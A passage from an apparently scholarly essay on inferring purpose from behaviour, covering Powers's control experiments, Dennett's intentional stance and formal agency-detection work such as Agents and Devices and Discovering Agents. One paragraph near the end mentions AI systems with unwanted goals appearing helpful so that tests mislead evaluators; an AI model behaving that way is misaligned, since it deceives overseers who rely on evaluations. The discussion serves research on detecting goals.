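A rat that has learned to press a lever when a light comes on will move right if it is to the left of the lever and left if it is to the right. The same light is followed by opposite movements, but the lever goes down each time. Some psychologists proposed that cues in the surroundings adjust the rat's response to the light. Powers objected that nobody had identified all these cues, that they would have to steer tired muscles with great precision, and that they could not explain success in a new situation. He concluded that the movements vary in order to produce the same result.

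Negative feedback can explain this. Powers held that a feedback system controls its input, meaning the quantity it senses, and he thought most people were wrong to say that it controls its output. A thermostat keeps the temperature at its sensor near the setting, while its output, the heating, rises and falls with the weather. If someone puts a lamp beside the sensor, the heating goes off and the rest of the room gets cold.

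Powers blamed part of the confusion on a diagram in Wiener's *Cybernetics*. The arrow labelled "input" stands for the reference value, which the user of a machine sets, but psychologists took it for a stimulus reaching the senses. Powers argued that processes inside an animal's body set its reference value, and that nobody can adjust it directly from outside. He called this internal reference value a purpose.

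### Why the response mirrors the disturbance

Suppose a person uses a handle to keep a spot of light at a chosen height *r* on a screen, while a computer adds a disturbance *d* that she cannot see. The height of the spot, *i*, is the sum of the handle's position, *o*, and the disturbance:

*i* = *o* + *d*.

She moves the handle in proportion to the remaining error, and the gain *G* measures how strongly she does so:

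*o* = *G*(*r* − *i*).

Both equations hold at once, and solving them together gives

*i* = (*Gr* + *d*)/(1 + *G*) and *o* = *G*(*r* − *d*)/(1 + *G*).

When *G* is large, *i* is close to *r* and *o* is close to *r* − *d*. The spot hardly moves, and the handle mirrors the disturbance. The table shows what happens if she wants the spot at 0 and the disturbance is 10:

| | Spot | Handle |
|---|---|---|
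| Nobody moves the handle | 10 | 0 |
| Gain of 30 | 0.32 | −9.68 |
| Gain of 60 | 0.16 | −9.84 |
| Gain of 30, handle half as effective | 0.63 | −18.75 |

Doubling the person's gain changes the handle's position by less than 2 per cent, but halving the handle's effect on the spot almost doubles how far she moves the handle. An experimenter who called the disturbance a stimulus and the handle movement a response would find a precise law connecting them, but that law would mostly describe the handle. Powers used the term "behavioural illusion" for the natural mistake of taking it for a law about the person.

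A loop with a gain of 30 can be stable because gain measures how far the handle would eventually go if the error lasted, and an arm takes time to get there. If the arm made the whole correction at once, it would swing more and more widely, as any machine does when it corrects by more than twice its error at each step. Powers showed that a step-by-step version of the loop settles if the handle moves only a small fraction of the way each time. With a gain of 30, the best fraction is 1/31. If a first error of 10 lasted, the handle would eventually go to −300. Moving 1/31 of that distance takes it to −9.68, which is where it should end up.

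### The test for the controlled variable

Cambridge Blog gives an everyday version of Powers's test. A mother whose baby is crying guesses that it wants to be fed, cleaned or comforted, and tries out her guesses. The formal version has five steps:

1. Propose a variable that the system may be controlling.
2. Choose a disturbance, and calculate how much it would change the variable if the system did nothing.
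3. Apply the disturbance and compare the actual change with the predicted one.
4. If the actual change is much smaller, check that the system's own action is cancelling the disturbance and that the system can sense the variable.
5. Try other disturbances, and revise the proposed variable until the actual change is as small a fraction of the predicted one as possible.

Powers imagined a soldier standing at attention with his arm straight down. A sideways force of one kilogram should raise the arm to about 30 degrees, but the arm moves only one degree, so the soldier is probably controlling its position. Then an officer orders him to point at a passing helicopter. His arm still resists a brief push, but over several seconds it drifts upwards and sideways. If the pilot changes course, the arm follows, and the angle between the arm and the soldier's line of sight to the helicopter stays near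 zero. Powers concluded that one control system keeps the arm pointing at the helicopter by changing the reference position of another, which holds the arm in place. In this hierarchy, higher systems explain why the soldier raises his arm and lower ones explain how. He may be pointing to obey the officer, but that would need a separate test.

The second step helps exclude the marble in its bowl, which Nagel had found hard to do. The prediction of 30 degrees already allows for gravity, which pulls a hanging arm back down. If an observer predicting the marble's movement likewise allows for gravity and the slope of the bowl, the marble moves exactly as far as predicted, so nothing is controlling its position. But an engineer who included the thermostat's wiring in the calculation could predict the room's temperature just as well. The observer therefore has to decide which forces belong to the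 system before starting the test.

### The 1978 experiments

In Powers's experiments, a practised subject sat at a screen holding a control stick that pivoted near the elbow. A short bar of light moved up and down over a fixed grid of dots. A computer set the bar's height sixty times a second by adding the stick's position to a slowly changing random number, which the subject could detect only by its effect on the bar. A typical run lasted a minute. Powers did not report how many people took part.

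Powers first asked subjects to keep the bar level with the centre row of dots. The bar typically deviated by about 2 per cent of the full scale, while the handle traced a mirror image of the disturbance. He estimated that most practised subjects had a gain of at least 30. When he asked subjects to hold the bar in "some other position", they did equally well at heights they picked themselves, so the apparatus had not determined the reference value.

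In the third experiment, subjects moved the bar up and down in a slow rhythm. Without a disturbance, the handle moved in the same rhythm. Once the disturbance began, the handle made large irregular movements while the bar kept its rhythm, though Powers judged this only by eye. Anyone watching only the subject's hand would have had trouble guessing what the subject was doing.

In the fourth experiment, Powers deliberately produced the behavioural illusion by changing the link between handle and bar. The handle now had only a third as much effect near the centre of the screen as at the edges. Most subjects noticed nothing, and the bar stayed as steady as before, but the curve relating their movements to the disturbance changed to the one the new link required. In a more extreme version, the link reversed near the centre, so corrections there made the error worse. A few subjects complained that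 the handle was broken, but they learned to jump quickly across that region.

Powers then showed four bars side by side, each with its own disturbance. Moving the handle pushed the first and third bars one way and the second and fourth the other way. He asked subjects to pick one bar and hold it steady. Across all six experiments, he reported these typical correlations, ignoring their signs:

| Quantities compared | Correlation |
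|---|---|
| Handle and the disturbance to the controlled quantity | Above 0.99 |
| Controlled quantity and either its disturbance or the handle | Below 0.1 |
| Handle and either an uncontrolled quantity or its disturbance | 0 to 0.8 |

The first two rows are surprising because the disturbance could affect the subject only through the bar, yet the bar's position was almost uncorrelated with both the disturbance and the handle. A researcher using a standard analysis would have discarded the bar as irrelevant. Many methods for inferring causes from data assume "Faithfulness", roughly that causally connected variables will also be correlated. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) shows that control systems regularly violate this assumption, because holding a variable steady removes the correlation.

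The simple equations above cannot explain the low correlations, because in them the spot's error is always 1/31 of the disturbance, which is a perfect correlation. Powers's data suggested that the handle kept moving for as long as an error lasted, at a speed that depended on the error. If so, the error mainly reflected how fast the disturbance was changing, which over a long run is unrelated to the disturbance's size. A researcher who compared the error with the handle's *speed* would probably have found a connection. Powers wrote that "the very basis of experimental psychology breaks down" for such systems, but a safer conclusion is that psychologists can miss a cause if they compare the wrong measurements.

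### Intended effects and side effects

Every movement of the handle moved all four bars, so three of its four effects were side effects. To find the intended effect, Powers calculated how much each bar would have varied if the handle and the disturbances had been unrelated, and compared this with how much it actually varied. His stability factor is zero if the two match and negative if the bar is steadier than expected. In the simpler experiments, it was typically between −4 and −9 for the controlled bar. For the others, it ranged from −1 to 1 in short runs and came close to 0 in ten-minute runs. When he covered the controlled bar with a strip of cardboard, the subject could no longer keep it steady, but covering the other bars made no difference.

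Powers's test is a clear advance on Singer's method, which took the usual result of an act as its purpose. All the bars regularly moved when the handle did, and the handle's movement could correlate as highly as 0.8 with an unintended effect. *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* (Yin, 2013) gives the everyday example of a man who gets tired carrying a sofa into his living room. If tiredness were his purpose, he would turn down an offer to carry it for him, but if he only wants the sofa indoors, he will accept.

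The test can also reveal a purpose that the system seldom achieves. In 1973 the psychologist William Baum wrote to *Science* that behaviourists already had an account of purpose, because they explained behaviour by its consequences. Powers replied that when he goes bowling, his purpose is to see the first ball knock down all the pins, but he generally sees something else. Baum could answer, as Wright might have, that an occasional success is enough to keep people bowling. But Powers's account does not depend on the past, so an experimenter could test for a purpose even in the accidental copy of a trained rat that raised a difficulty for Wright.

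### Yin's case against linear causation

Yin, a neuroscientist at Duke University, argues that psychology and neuroscience still rely on what he calls linear causation, in which a stimulus enters an animal, the nervous system transforms it, and behaviour comes out. When someone holds an umbrella steady in a gusty wind, the wind and the arm push the umbrella in opposite directions, so recordings would show a high correlation between the wind and the activity of the arm muscles. This could look as if the nervous system turned wind into muscle contractions, but the correlation would disappear if the person stopped trying to keep the umbrella steady.

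Yin ran an experiment of his own in which six hungry rats pressed a lever for food pellets. He raised the average number of presses needed for each pellet from 5 to 10 and then to 20. The rats pressed faster, and their pellet rate stayed roughly constant. A theory in which less reward weakens the rewarded behaviour would predict slower pressing. Powers's theory predicts the increase, because a rat that keeps its pellet rate at *p* when each pellet requires *n* presses has to press at a rate of *np*. Powers had also predicted that adding free pellets at a rate *f* would reduce the pressing rate to *n*(*p* − *f*), and that pressing would stop when *f* reached *p*.

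Yin concludes that linear causation is "always wrong in explaining the behavior of control systems". This is true of attempts to explain an animal's behaviour by a single function from stimulus to response. But every part of the feedback loop still works by ordinary causes, and Powers simulated the loop on a computer one step at a time. Feedback only makes it misleading to study one part of the loop alone.

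Researchers have also disputed a recent claim that the behavioural illusion occurs outside the laboratory tasks Powers designed. When people draw, they slow down on tight curves, and their speed varies roughly as a fixed power of the curvature. Many scientists think this law reveals something about how the brain produces movement, but Marken and Shaffer argued in 2017 that it is an example of the illusion. Zago, Matic and colleagues (2018), in *The speed-curvature power law of movements*, rejected the idea that the law is trivial. They confirmed that the exponent varies with the shape people draw and with their surroundings, and they gave mathematical and physical examples that break the law. Marken and Shaffer defended their view in a reply. The counterexamples are good evidence that the law does not follow from mathematics alone. They do not count against the tracking experiments, where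 Powers had programmed the link between handle and bar and could calculate what it would produce. Someone who suspects the illusion elsewhere needs to identify the controlled variable and how the person's actions affect it before dismissing a law of behaviour.

### What the test can miss

An observer has to know what disturbed the system, and usually has to disturb it deliberately. The disturbance must also be of the right size and speed. If someone pulls the prey away just after a cuttlefish has begun to shoot out its tentacles, the tentacles miss. Yin points out that the disturbance may simply have been too abrupt for the animal to correct, just as a hurricane can blow a pigeon about like a stone. But the cuttlefish may be unable to adjust its strike once it has begun, as a frog is when it strikes at a fly. In that case, a disturbance during the strike would not reveal the purpose.

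The result also depends on which variables the observer thinks to test. In Powers's last experiment, he asked subjects to hold constant some aspect of the display other than the position of a single bar. Some kept the first and fourth bars level with each other while both wandered up and down. Others could have kept three bars in a straight line or at a fixed angle. Powers counted 16 quantities that a subject could control with the handle, only one at a time, including the four single positions. An observer who tested only the single positions might have concluded that the subject was not controlling anything. Similarly, Yin's rats may have been controlling the amount of food rather than the number of pellets. Yin could find out by doubling the size of the pellets and seeing whether the rats pressed half as often.

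Even a well-chosen test shows only what the system is holding steady at the time. When subjects kept the bar level with the centre row, Powers could learn that they were also able to hold it higher or make it move in a rhythm only by asking them to do something else. Yin describes a frog whose brain has been disconnected from its spinal cord. It can still wipe an irritating chemical off its foreleg with a hind leg, and if an experimenter moves the foreleg, the hind leg moves differently and still reaches the right place. The frog seems to pass Powers's test for controlling the irritation, but this gives no reason to think it could adopt another end, as Ackoff's definition of a purposeful system requires.

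Powers also built a computer model to perform the task with the altered handle. Except for the first move, its results were indistinguishable from a real subject's.

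## Since 1967: purpose as one of two descriptions that fit the same behaviour

Powers could predict a subject's hand movements by running his equations one step at a time, or by assuming that she was keeping the bar level and working out where the handle had to be. Since 1967, several theorists have treated talk of goals as the second kind of description, which an observer can choose to use and which is useful only if it predicts well. The 1950 dispute was about whether a machine has a purpose or the observer supplies it. These later theorists hold that the observer supplies the description, but that some descriptions predict much better than others.

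### Specifying a system by its goal

Mesarovic (1967), in *General Systems Theory and Its Mathematical Foundation*, distinguished two ways of specifying how a system behaves. A terminal description divides the relevant quantities into inputs and outputs and gives a rule leading from one to the other, often using an internal state. A goal-seeking description states a goal and describes the behaviour in terms of it. For example, a terminal description of a route planner could in principle list the quickest route between every pair of addresses in a country, while a goal-seeking description could just say that it finds the quickest route. Mesarovic wrote that the need for goal-seeking descriptions was purely technical and not philosophical, because sometimes nobody has a usable formula for the terminal description.

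His formal definition separates what a decision-maker controls, *m*, from what it does not control, *u*. Suppose a heater at setting *m* keeps a room *m* degrees warmer than the outdoor temperature *u*. A performance function *G* gives the gap between the room's temperature and 20 degrees. A tolerance function *T* gives the largest acceptable gap, say 3 degrees, and a relation *R* holds when the gap is no larger than that. The setting satisfies the goal over a range of weather *U*′ if

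(*G*(*m*, *u*), *T*(*u*)) is in *R* for every *u* in *U*′.

A setting of 15 satisfies the goal when the outdoor temperature is between 2 and 8 degrees, since the room is then between 17 and 23. It fails when the outdoor temperature is 0. In Mesarovic's feedback version, the decision-maker also receives the system's output and can choose a different *m*.

The definition does not limit the choice of *R*. If *R* holds for every pair of values, every setting of every heater satisfies the goal, even if the heater is unplugged. This is harmless for an engineer who wants a short specification, but it means we learn nothing about a system from its having a goal in Mesarovic's sense until we compare the goal-seeking description with the terminal one.

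### Dennett's chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considered someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. From the physical stance, the player would trace the currents through the circuits, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, the player would follow the program's instructions and assume that every part does its job, but even the designers of the best chess programs could no longer predict moves this way. The player's best hope was the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and then looking for its best move.

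Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The system need not really have them, and he thought the decision to treat it this way, which he called taking the intentional stance, was "not intrinsically right or wrong". The same person could take the intentional stance when playing against a computer, the design stance when improving its program and the physical stance when repairing it.

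The method's weakness is that an observer has to infer beliefs and desires together. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, nearly everyone would predict that it will go for the cheese. If it walks towards the cat, an observer can suppose that it has not noticed the cat or is not afraid of cats. Dennett observed that people usually try such adjustments before doubting that the creature is rational. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a triad of beliefs, desires and actions, of which an observer often knows only the actions.

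Dennett thought that an animal's needs, the regularities in its behaviour and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well would constrain these guesses. The assumption about natural selection does not apply to a machine. The builder's aims could replace it, but an observer who consults the builder is no longer relying on behaviour.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives the usual requirement that ascribing beliefs and desires to a system must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. If successful prediction were enough, a thermometer might count as believing that the room is warm. The requirement also excludes the marble in its bowl. "It wants to reach the bottom" predicts where the marble will stop, but mechanics also predicts how fast it will roll and how far it will overshoot.

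In his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett held that to be a believer is nothing more than to be reliably predictable from the intentional stance. Some readers took this to mean that beliefs were convenient fictions. Dennett replied in *Real Patterns* (1991) with pictures of 900 dots, made by a program that alternated ten black dots with ten white ones but got some wrong. One can transmit such a picture exactly by sending all 900 dots at one bit each, or by sending the rule and a list of exceptions. If 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, an ideal code for the exceptions needs about 73 bits. At 25 per cent it needs about 730, and at 50 per cent it needs 900, so the rule saves nothing.

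Dennett holds that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it, whether or not anyone has found that description. By this standard, a mouse's desire for cheese is real if mentioning it shortens the account of what the mouse does, even when the account includes a list of the times the mouse went the wrong way.

But two people can find different patterns in the same noisy picture and list different exceptions. Dennett accepted that they could also ascribe different beliefs to someone with equal success, and that there may be no deeper fact that settles which of them is right. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how much realism this leaves, and proposes a stricter test based on whether a short program could interpret the physical system as having the pattern.

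The British management consultant Stafford Beer had a much shorter rule, which he used from 1979 onwards: "the purpose of a system is what it does". He saw no point in claiming that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do. The slogan is a useful warning against trusting an organisation's account of itself. Ackoff similarly distrusted the stated aims of corporations. But the slogan fails as a definition because it counts every side effect as a purpose. Powers's subjects, for example, moved all four bars whenever they moved the handle, but they were trying to steady only one. Beer reasoned that the railway's purpose must be to discourage him from travelling by train, and he conceded that observers impute purposes to systems. His slogan gives observers no way to find out which of those purposes predict anything.

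### Eight trips to a lamp

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. In their terms, a device is a description that gives a system's outputs directly from what has happened so far. An agent is a description that gives a goal and derives the outputs from it. The observer draws up a set of devices and a set of agents, gives each member a weight, and works out the average probability of the observed behaviour under each set. If the two sets are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

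P(agent | behaviour) = *M*g / (*M*g + *M*d),

where *M*g is the average for the agents and *M*d the average for the devices. An agent need not be perfect. It usually takes one of the best actions for its goal but errs with some probability *ε*.

Suppose that in each of eight trials, someone places a lamp at random to the left or right of a small moving object, which might be an animal or a robot. The object goes to the lamp every time.

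| Description of the mover | Probability of 8 out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Seeks the lamp, errs one time in ten | 0.9⁸ = 0.43 |
| Tosses a coin | 1/256 = 0.004 |
| Copies the lamp's direction by reflex, errs one time in ten | 0.43 |
| Copies the lamp's direction by reflex, never errs | 1 |

The run is about 110 times as likely if the mover is a seeker as it is if the mover is a coin-tosser. If these were the only two possibilities and equally likely at first, the probability that the mover is a seeker would now be 0.99. But the run is just as likely under a reflex with the same error rate as the seeker, and more than twice as likely under a perfect reflex. The eight trials are therefore strong evidence that the lamp's position affects where the mover goes, but no evidence that the mover is pursuing the lamp.

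The observer seldom knows the error rate. Orseau and colleagues let *ε* take any value from 0 to 1 with equal weight, so the seeker's probability becomes

∫₀¹ (1 − *ε*)⁸ d*ε* = 1/9.

This reduces its lead over the coin-tosser from 110 to about 28. Their devices also have unknown probabilities, a separate set for each situation. Suppose the lamp was on each side four times, and the device goes left with one unknown probability when the lamp is on the left and another when it is on the right. The run then has a probability of 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25 for the device, and the seeker leads by 25 to 9. After 80 perfect trials, 40 on each side, the seeker leads by 1,681 to 81, or about 21 to 1.

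Each trial seems to strengthen the case for an agent, even though a simple reflex would have produced the same movements. The seeker gains probability because its description contains one unknown number and the device's contains two. If the observer replaces the device with one that copies the lamp's direction and has a single unknown error rate, the two descriptions tie again, however many trials there are. The calculation therefore measures how concisely each set of descriptions accounts for the behaviour. Orseau and colleagues call the result a subjective probability and accept that it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

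### The triangle and the balloons

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle in a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and the contents of the square in front of it. This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion possible fixed rules. An agent's goal was to reach one of the four balloons.

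| Path | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| Along the walls | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Towards the magenta balloon, then to the green one | Agent, if goals can change | Hundreds of trillions to 1 |
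| 100 random moves | Device | 12 to 1 |

Most of these results agree with common sense. The clumsy trip to the blue balloon gave stronger evidence of a goal than the perfect trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and no simple reaction to nearby squares would have led there. The result for the path with a change of goal is less intuitive. Agents that had to keep the same goal throughout explained that path much worse than devices did, so the verdict depended on whether the observer had allowed for a change. Neither agents nor devices explained the random moves well, but the formula must divide all the probability between the two, and devices got 92 per cent of it.

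An experimenter could make the triangle follow any sequence of moves, so a person with a purpose may have steered it along the walls. The odds would have been the same, because they compare descriptions of the path and do not identify what moved the triangle. The devices were also limited because they could sense only nearby objects. One that could sense the direction of a distant balloon, as the reflex senses the lamp, would have been a stronger rival.

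In a more general version, the observer includes every device that a computer program can describe, and halves a device's weight for every extra bit in its program. Some of these programs contain a planner and a goal, so they behave exactly like an agent. If the planner takes 50 bits, no amount of behaviour can favour the agents by more than 2⁵⁰ to 1. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take long to run, which would give these imitations less weight. Almost everything might then look like an agent, so they propose giving complicated goals less weight too. This adjustment is reasonable, but the observed behaviour doesn't determine how large it should be.

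The list of goals raises a similar difficulty. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse that runs to some cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Swapping the cheese for another food might separate these goals, but an observer can always describe a goal more finely. They conclude that measures of goal-directedness are not objective and show only how well a formal model fits a system. This is true of the lamp, where the odds changed whenever the list of devices changed. But the odds are not arbitrary, because two observers who agree on their lists and weights will calculate the same odds, and a new trial can overturn them.

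A good new trial would put a wall in front of the lamp, so that the only route to it starts in the opposite direction. The simple reflex heads for the lamp and gets stuck. If seeker and reflex each err one time in ten, a first step in the opposite direction has a probability of 0.9 for the seeker and 0.1 for the reflex, and three such steps in separate trials favour the seeker by 729 to 1. A more elaborate reflex could also get round the wall, but it would need an extra rule for walls, and perhaps another for ditches, while "it seeks the lamp" would still describe the seeker. An observer can also test the mover by changing what its actions bring about, and this test became central to causal definitions of agency after 2022.

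### A goal for every machine

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask which systems an observer can describe as pursuing a goal when free to ascribe any beliefs to them. They assume that the observer knows the system's whole policy, meaning the probability of each action after every possible history. The observer then imagines a world, called a teleo-environment, that receives the system's actions, sends it inputs and sometimes registers a success, which the system may be unable to detect. If no other policy would be more likely to achieve at least one success there, the observer may describe the system as believing that it lives in that world and wanting to succeed in it.

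Every system passes this test, since all policies are equally good in a world where success never happens. A stricter test requires the system's policy to be the *only* best one. McGregor and colleagues proved that deterministic systems pass this test and no others do. A policy that chooses at random is a mixture of deterministic policies, and a mixture cannot do better than the best policy in it, so it is never the only best one. For any deterministic system, the observer can imagine a world in which any departure from what the system does makes success impossible. Even a marble passes if the observer records its movement in steps, because the observer can imagine a world in which success requires it to roll exactly as it does.

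McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognise agents by special features of their behaviour, and they name *Agents and Devices* as a method that must address it. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether such methods can separate agents from other systems even in principle.

The theorem weakens the lamp calculation less than this suggests, because that calculation compares goals instead of asking whether a suitable one exists. Describing a world in which the marble must roll exactly as it does takes about as long as describing how it rolls. An observer who favours short descriptions would therefore give that goal almost no weight. McGregor and colleagues also doubt that anyone would find such a belief useful for explaining a real agent, and they acknowledge as a limitation that their theory cannot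 yet determine which ascriptions are better. They have shown that "some goal fits this behaviour" is never informative by itself.

Their theory also illustrates how easily an observer can mistake a system's wants for its beliefs. Suppose a system has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at its first step and cannot tell whether it did. Action A would bring a second success if the first step succeeded, but only action B can bring a first success if it failed. A system that wants to succeed at least once should choose B, which guarantees it, whereas A leaves the chance at 90 per cent. An observer who sees the system choose B might wrongly conclude that it believes the first step probably failed.

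Limits on memory can make a purpose even harder to see. In one version of an old puzzle, a driver has to take the second of two identical turnings but cannot remember whether she has passed the first. She will turn too early if she always turns, and miss her road if she never does. Her best chance of success is one in four, which she gets by tossing a coin at each turning. A record of her turns would look as random as the coin-tosser's trips to the lamp.

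### Wanting the dark and getting it wrong

In the lamp calculation, the observer assumed that a seeker errs at random. People also make systematic mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn without knowing what kind of mistakes to expect. They represent a person by a reward function *R*, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of her skill, errors and biases. The observer sees only her policy *π*, and any pair for which *p*(*R*) = *π* fits it perfectly. All of these fit a mover that always goes to the lamp:

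| What it wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Light | Takes the best action |
| Darkness | Takes the worst action |
| Nothing | Goes to the lamp whatever it wants |

The formula that Orseau and colleagues used already included the second possibility, since they allowed error rates up to 1. A mover that seeks darkness and is wrong 8 times out of 8 also has a probability of 1/9.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner (a way of turning rewards into behaviour) that produces that policy from that reward function. Watching a person for longer would not reveal which reward function is hers, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows her complete policy and how the world responds to it.

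A scientist would normally prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Reversing both, so that the person wants the opposite but acts against those wants, barely lengthens the program. Favouring short programs therefore cannot distinguish what the person wants from what they hate. A pair in which the person wants nothing is among the shortest, because it consists of little more than the policy.

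A believable account of a person would probably need a longer program. It would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The need for a longer program is a conjecture, supported by examples of human bias and disagreement about what is rational. The proofs also require a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code, but ordinary languages easily meet that condition.

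The result makes Ackoff's traveller harder to interpret. Showing her the punctuality records can help reveal whether she wants to be on time or to see the coast, but only if the observer assumes that she will use them sensibly, since a traveller who reacts perversely to good information could want either.

In practice, people often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", which they did not learn from observation alone. One such assumption might be that people do not reliably choose what they like least. Almost everyone would accept this, and it rules out describing a mover as seeking darkness and always failing. It does not settle less extreme cases, such as whether a smoker wants cigarettes or wants to stop and keeps failing.

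Evidence about what happens inside a system may also help. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and decides to call, while Bob has been betting as if his hand were stronger. She may want his money and expect to win because of the cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he seems so confident. An observer who could see that her decision procedure used only the cards would have good evidence that she wanted the money, but he would first have to know which of her brain states stood for the cards.

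*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that anyone who infers agency only from behaviour is treating the behaviour as the agency, even though quite different processes can produce the same behaviour. This is a practical problem with some AI systems. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with unwanted goals may appear helpful because helpful behaviour serves those goals, so doing well on a test is weaker evidence of which goals it is pursuing.

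### Predicting a system in a new setting

Even an observer who knows a system's goal may be unable to predict what it will do in a new setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an AI system always picks the action from which it expects the most utility, and that the observer can measure this utility. The paper also assumes that the system is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each action in the setting where the observer has watched it. The observer has data on the outcomes of every available action in that setting.

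In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for five equally common types of patient. Two of the types have blood pressure at a particular level, and at that level treatment 0 helps one of them while treatment 1 helps both. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to the same level. The data do not show how the other three types would respond at that level, so the AI could expect anything from no benefit to benefit for all three:

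| | Types known to benefit | Others that might | Share the AI may expect to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 1 of 5 | 0 to 3 | 20 to 80 per cent |
| Treatment 1 | 2 of 5 | 0 to 3 | 40 to 100 per cent |

The AI estimates that treatment 1 could be anywhere from 40 percentage points worse than treatment 0 to 80 points better. One AI might expect success rates of 80 per cent for treatment 1 and 20 per cent for treatment 0, while another expects 40 per cent for treatment 1 and 80 per cent for treatment 0. Both sets of expectations fit the old data perfectly, but the two AIs would choose different treatments for the new patients.

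The observer can conclude more if the new setting resembles the old one more closely. Suppose four of the five types had already had that blood pressure, and treatment 1 had helped all four but treatment 0 only one. The AI would then expect treatment 1 to help at least 80 per cent of patients and treatment 0 to help at most 40 per cent, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues proved exactly when an observer can draw such a conclusion for changes that fix a variable at a known value. If the observer and the AI know only that something about blood pressure will be different, the observer cannot rule out either treatment, however much old data there is.

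Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the AI's expectations can be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between probabilities, treatment 1 could be 55 points worse instead of 40. The AI might also have learned its own idea of health. If it counts a patient as healthy at least 90 per cent of the time when the measured result is good, the guaranteed limit is 64 points. Without any such link between the AI's idea of health and the measured result, the old data would not limit the AI's preference at all. This matters because training usually shows only that a system's goal led to good scores, and several goals can do that.

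Even in the old setting, an AI's behaviour does not reveal all of its beliefs. Bellot and colleagues considered whether the AI expects that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group, such as another sex. They proved that its behaviour can never show that it believes its decisions are unfair in this sense, or that it believes they are nearly fair. Behaviour does give some bounds on how much harm the AI believes its decisions cause.

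The three results start from different knowledge, so different evidence would help with each:

| | What the observer knows | What remains open | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGregor and colleagues | The complete policy | Goals and beliefs together | A way to rank ascriptions, perhaps using limits on memory or computation |
| Armstrong and Mindermann | The complete policy and how the world responds | What the person wants and how she errs | Assumptions about human error, or evidence about internal processes |
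| Bellot and colleagues | The utility, that the system maximises it, and the outcomes of every action in one setting | What the system expects in a new setting | Data from more settings, or knowledge of which variables affect which |

An observer who knew the AI's complete policy, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, would not need Bellot and colleagues' ranges, because he would already know which treatment the AI gives to patients on the second drug. But without some assumption about how the AI errs, he still could not tell whether it was trying to cure those patients.

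## Since 2022: purpose as the dependence of action on its effects

A mover that repeatedly goes to a lamp may be pursuing the lamp or only responding to its direction by reflex. One way to find out is to change the effects of the mover's actions, for example by crossing the wires to its wheels so that steering left takes it right. A simple reflex would keep sending the same signals and carry the mover away from the lamp. If the mover instead changes its signals until it reaches the lamp again, it probably steered as it did before because that got it to the lamp.

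### The adaptation criterion

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, based a definition of agency on experiments of this kind. They propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues think that Orseau and colleagues' method could wrongly classify the rock as an agent, because it uses only a system's actual behaviour.

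The definition resembles Wright's formula. But on one reading, his formula depends on a system's past, so the accidental copy of a trained rat has no purpose when it first presses its lever. Kenton and colleagues instead ask what a system would do if its actions had different effects. The copy could pass that test on its first day, if it can still learn.

They work with causal graphs, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second. In their main example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares and tries to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it goes the way it intended with probability *p* and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q*. The graph is

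choice → position → cheese.

If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

| *p* | *q* | Chance if it tries right | Chance if it tries left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |

A mouse that knew how the ice behaved and where the cheese usually was would change its choice from row to row. To represent this, Kenton and colleagues add a "mechanism" variable for each ordinary one. The ordinary variables describe what happens in a single trial, and the mechanisms are the rules that govern them, here *p*, *q* and the mouse's policy. They identify an agent by an arrow into its policy from the mechanisms that determine what its actions achieve.

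Their discovery procedure finds these arrows by experiment:

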